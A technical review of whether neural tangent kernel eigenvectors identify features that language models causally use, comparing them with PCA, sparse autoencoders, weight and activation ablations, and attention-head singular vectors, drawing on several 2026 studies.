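With activations alone, the contrast between dog and kite has eigenvalue 0.7, and the contrast between verb and noun has eigenvalue 0.3. With the gradient factor included, these become 0.49 and 1.41. One of the top two eigenvectors is constant here, so an experimenter who kept only those two would find the topic with PCA and the type of word with the kernel.

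All 14 of Lin's labels describe the word the model predicts, and the kernel comes from the gradients of that same prediction, so the choice of labels could favour the kernel. Labels that have little to do with the next word, such as whether the story is about an animal, would test this. If the kernel's advantage disappeared or reversed with those labels, Lin's result would be mainly about output grammar rather than features in general.

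Gradients may not explain the whole advantage, though, because g hardly varies between passages near the end of the network. After the last layer, g is a row of U, apart from the effect of normalisation. The best eigenvectors came from layers 11 to 17, where 17 is the last, so in some cases the kernel was probably close to a plain comparison of the MLP's hidden activations. The baseline used the residual stream, which also contains everything that earlier layers added. PCA of the MLP's hidden activations would separate the effect of the gradients from the effect of using different activations. It would also take little compute, since PCA needs one forward pass over the passages, while Lin's method needs 50 multiplications in each of 18 layers.

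*Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) suggests that gradients can help find meaningful directions even when the labels are not about the next word. It averaged the Jacobian (the table of derivatives) from the activations in one layer of Gemma-2-2B to the final activations at the same and later positions, then kept the 1,536 of 2,304 directions that most affected the final activations. On one benchmark, simple probes recovered semantic properties better from these directions than from the raw activations, but results on a second benchmark were mixed. These gradients are with respect to activations, not weights, so the result supports the general idea behind the kernel more than the kernel itself.

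In principle, the directions that most affect the output can be entirely different from the directions in which activations vary most. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a direction picked out by an averaged Jacobian can account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it. In practice the two overlap. In the paper's tests on four language models, small changes along principal components had a surprisingly large effect on the final activations compared with changes along random directions. This may be why PCA came within a few points of the kernel on most of Lin's labels.

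A sparse autoencoder would also be a stronger competitor than PCA. It is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and it is a common tool for finding features. Lin left it out because about 65,000 tokens are probably too few to train one, and counts the kernel's lower data requirement as an advantage. But several trained autoencoders already exist for Gemma-2-2B, so repeating the kernel experiment on that model would allow a direct comparison.

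### Moving the weights along an eigenvector's partner

All of this evidence is correlational, as Lin acknowledges. The most obvious intervention is to move the weights a small distance ε along uᵢ, the direction in weight space that corresponds to the eigenvector vᵢ, which changes the outputs by about ε√λᵢ vᵢ. If vᵢ tracks infinitives, this should raise or lower certain logits mainly on passages where an infinitive comes next.

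That outcome follows from the definition of the kernel, so observing it would reveal little about the model. It shows how easily training could change the outputs in that pattern, not what the network computes when it runs. A network with two weights makes the difference clear:

f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂, with a = 1 and b = 0

For the inputs (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), the gradient is (x₁, x₂), so the leading eigenvector is proportional to x₂, with eigenvalue 36, and the next is proportional to x₁, with eigenvalue 4.

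| | x₂, leading eigenvector | x₁, next eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change in each output if the weight grows by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Size of change in each output if the variable is set to zero | 0 | 1 |

The network ignores x₂ completely, yet x₂ gives the leading eigenvector, and a small change in the weights has its largest effect there.

The same thing can happen in a language model. The kernel for the unembedding matrix U depends on the final activations but not on the weights in U. Replacing U with random numbers would ruin the model's predictions but leave this kernel unchanged. Its leading eigenvectors therefore cannot show which final activations the model uses to make predictions.

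The Jacobian lens is a recent tool that uses an averaged Jacobian to translate a model's internal activations into words. In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) trained a small adjustment to a model that erased chosen concepts from the lens's readout without changing the model's outputs. This is possible because derivatives also describe how the network would respond to activations that never occur on real text. The NTK uses derivatives with respect to weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but it is another case in which a network's sensitivity doesn't reliably indicate its behaviour.

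Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, tried something close to moving the weights along uᵢ in a larger model, Gemma-3 4B. Rosser computed the gradient of the loss on each of 5,000 training examples with respect to 2.2 million weights added for fine-tuning. A dictionary-learning algorithm then fitted 500 directions, called atoms, so that a combination of a few atoms could approximate each gradient. Atoms do not have to be orthogonal, which avoids one of the problems with eigenvectors. Rosser moved the weights along five of the atoms, in both directions and by five distances, and counted how often the model's answers showed the behaviour associated with each atom.

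| Behaviour | Unchanged model | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Code blocks | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Yes/no answers | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 58% | 59% | 8% |
| Asking for missing input | 50% | 55% | 0% |

The increase in bulleted lists is striking because the algorithm was not designed to look for lists. The decreases are harder to interpret. A large enough change in any direction can damage a model, and Rosser notes that the model's output stopped making sense after the largest changes along the yes/no atom. The highest and lowest figures also come from a set of ten settings, and Rosser compares them only with the unchanged model. Moving the weights equally far in random directions would show how much of the suppression is specific to the chosen directions. Even with that control, the experiment would show only that changing the weights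 along these directions can produce a behaviour, not that the original model relied on them to produce it.

### Removing part of the weights

Removing what is already there is a better way to test whether a network uses a variable than adding something new. In the two-weight example, we can delete the part of the weights that lies along uᵢ by replacing w with w − (w · uᵢ)uᵢ. For the leading eigenvector, this changes nothing because b is already zero. For the next one, it sets a to zero and the output vanishes. This test gives the right answer for both variables. It is less reliable in a deep network, where a deletion may be too large for the linear approximation and can disturb other computations.

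Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method does not use the NTK but is closely related to it. The directions uᵢ are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ. Once the outputs are weighted to suit the loss, this matrix also describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Merullo and colleagues approximate this curvature for each weight matrix by combining the average similarity structure of the activations entering it with that of the gradients returning to it. This splits the weight matrix into components, which they rank by curvature.

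They took OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, and edited MLP matrices in three of its layers. They kept the components that account for 60% of the curvature and deleted the others. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of the memorised training passages exactly, and afterwards it could recite 3.4%. For memorised historical quotations, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model became somewhat worse at predicting general text, and the effect on other tasks varied widely.

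| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original and then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220.

The deleted components correspond to kernel eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which a search limited to the top 25 would miss. Deleting them impaired the model's recitation and, to some extent, its performance on facts and arithmetic. This is the best causal evidence so far that low-ranking directions can matter in a language model, but because whole bands of components were deleted together, it doesn't show whether any single one matters. The curvature ranking may not be essential. Merullo and colleagues also deleted small singular components of the weight matrices, which requires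 no gradients, and this reduced recitation in the 7B model about as much (to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations).

### Changing the kernel during training

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 experiment that intervenes most directly on the kernel. It investigates what causes the long delay in grokking during training. In their theory, weight decay acts like a ridge penalty and leaves a share c/(Λ + c) of the target unlearned along an eigenvector with eigenvalue Λ, where c depends on the weight decay and the depth. The relative error is therefore largest where Λ is small. This error makes the kernel keep growing in directions that suit the task until the network can answer new questions.

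If this is right, strengthening those directions early should make networks generalise sooner. Pracher and colleagues first trained a "teacher" network on addition modulo 97 and computed a 97 × 97 table of the average kernel similarity between examples for each pair of answers. They then trained 40 pairs of shallower networks. Each pair shared the same initial weights and data, but one network was also penalised for differing from the teacher's table during the first 3,000 of 30,000 updates. The penalised networks reached 50% accuracy on new examples after about 13,500 updates on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

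The penalty had ended long before either group generalised, so the early change had a lasting effect. It is less clear that the kernel's alignment caused that effect. The penalty could change the kernel only by changing the weights, which also changed the hidden activations, and Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that it may have altered other parts of training. The comparison networks had no penalty, so a further experiment with the answers in the teacher's table shuffled is needed to show whether the table's content matters. The result is about how a network learns its features. A trained network does not use its kernel to compute an answer, and the experiment does not show which features the finished network uses.

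### Removing a direction while the model runs

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have removed a direction derived from an NTK eigenvector from a language model's activations and measured the effect. Such an experiment would not be hard to do. For the output matrix of an MLP, uᵢ is a matrix of the same shape. Its largest singular component pairs a direction in the MLP's hidden activations with a direction d in the residual stream. An experimenter could remove d by replacing each residual stream activation h with h − (h · d)d, where d has length 1. If the model uses Lin's infinitive eigenvector, it should then become worse at predicting infinitives after "wanted to" while still predicting nouns after "the".

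*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) runs such a test on a direction found by another method. It removes the direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could otherwise restore it. The behaviour of interest fell from 21 of 50 test items to 9, and from 23 to 5 after swapping the two halves of the data. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23. For kernel directions, a random direction would be too weak a control, because activations usually vary little along it. Principal components with the same variance as the kernel directions would be a stricter control. They would also make Lin's comparison with PCA causal, since the better method would be the one whose directions have the larger and more specific effect.

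Removal can also mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that removing a feature tests whether it is necessary under the conditions tried, and that another feature may take over under different ones. Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient, but may bypass the computation that normally produces it. Deleting weights and replacing activations measure different things, as *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) points out, so the two tests could give different results for the same eigenvector. Copying the value along a direction from one passage into another is less disruptive, because the value stays within its usual range. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses the average change in output after such swaps to identify directions that a probe weights heavily but that have almost no effect.

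A test of cause could well give a null result. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a network trained on nested brackets whose activations encoded each position's nesting depth. Removing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder tests.

### How other features have fared

Researchers have tested other kinds of candidate feature more thoroughly, with mixed results. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The right name usually led by 3.71 logits. Removing one feature reduced this lead by 0.67 logits on average when the answer was the name that feature responds to, and had almost no effect otherwise. The features therefore contribute to the answer, but the model still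 chose correctly on 98% of prompts with 15 of them removed at once.

Sparse autoencoders have not done especially well on benchmarks either. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues summarise two benchmarks that include causal tests. On one, autoencoder features were not consistently better than alternatives at locating the variables a model uses. On the other, simpler methods were highly competitive at detecting concepts and steering models. An unsupervised method can therefore find readable features without finding the best places to intervene, and kernel eigenvectors could have the same weakness.

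The forum post *Deep Causal Transcoding* is encouraging for methods based on sensitivity. It trains a small network to imitate how changes to a language model's activations affect activations ten or more layers later. Adding the small network's input directions to the activations steers the language model, and removing its output directions changes behaviour in predictable ways. Both this method and the kernel analysis start from changes that have a large effect downstream, but this method finds directions in the activations themselves, so they can be tested immediately.

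The singular vectors of attention heads are another close relative, and they come from the weights alone. How strongly a head connects two tokens depends on rᵀΩs, where r and s are the tokens' activations and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. The singular value decomposition splits this score into terms:

rᵀΩs = Σₖ σₖ (r · pₖ)(qₖ · s)

Each term is large only if r contains the direction pₖ and s contains its partner qₖ. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy network whose features they could observe directly. They found that the directions pₖ and qₖ came to match the features the head needed, and proved that the match is exact for a single pair of features if the features as a whole are spread evenly in all directions.

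These directions are much easier to test than kernel eigenvectors because each has a definite role in one head. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) projects the output of each earlier component onto a head's singular vectors. This isolates the part of the output that can affect the head's attention, so an experimenter can change only that part. According to Franco and colleagues, earlier studies turned separate computations within one head on and off by intervening along individual singular vectors, and showed that features found this way affect a model's performance.

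In Pythia-160M, a small language model, Franco and colleagues examined the attention heads involved in choosing between two names. One to four singular vectors typically accounted for a head's attention to the relevant token. When they rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values, this concentration disappeared. The largest contributions often came from terms with some of the smallest singular values, so a search that began with the largest singular values and stopped after a few would have missed them.
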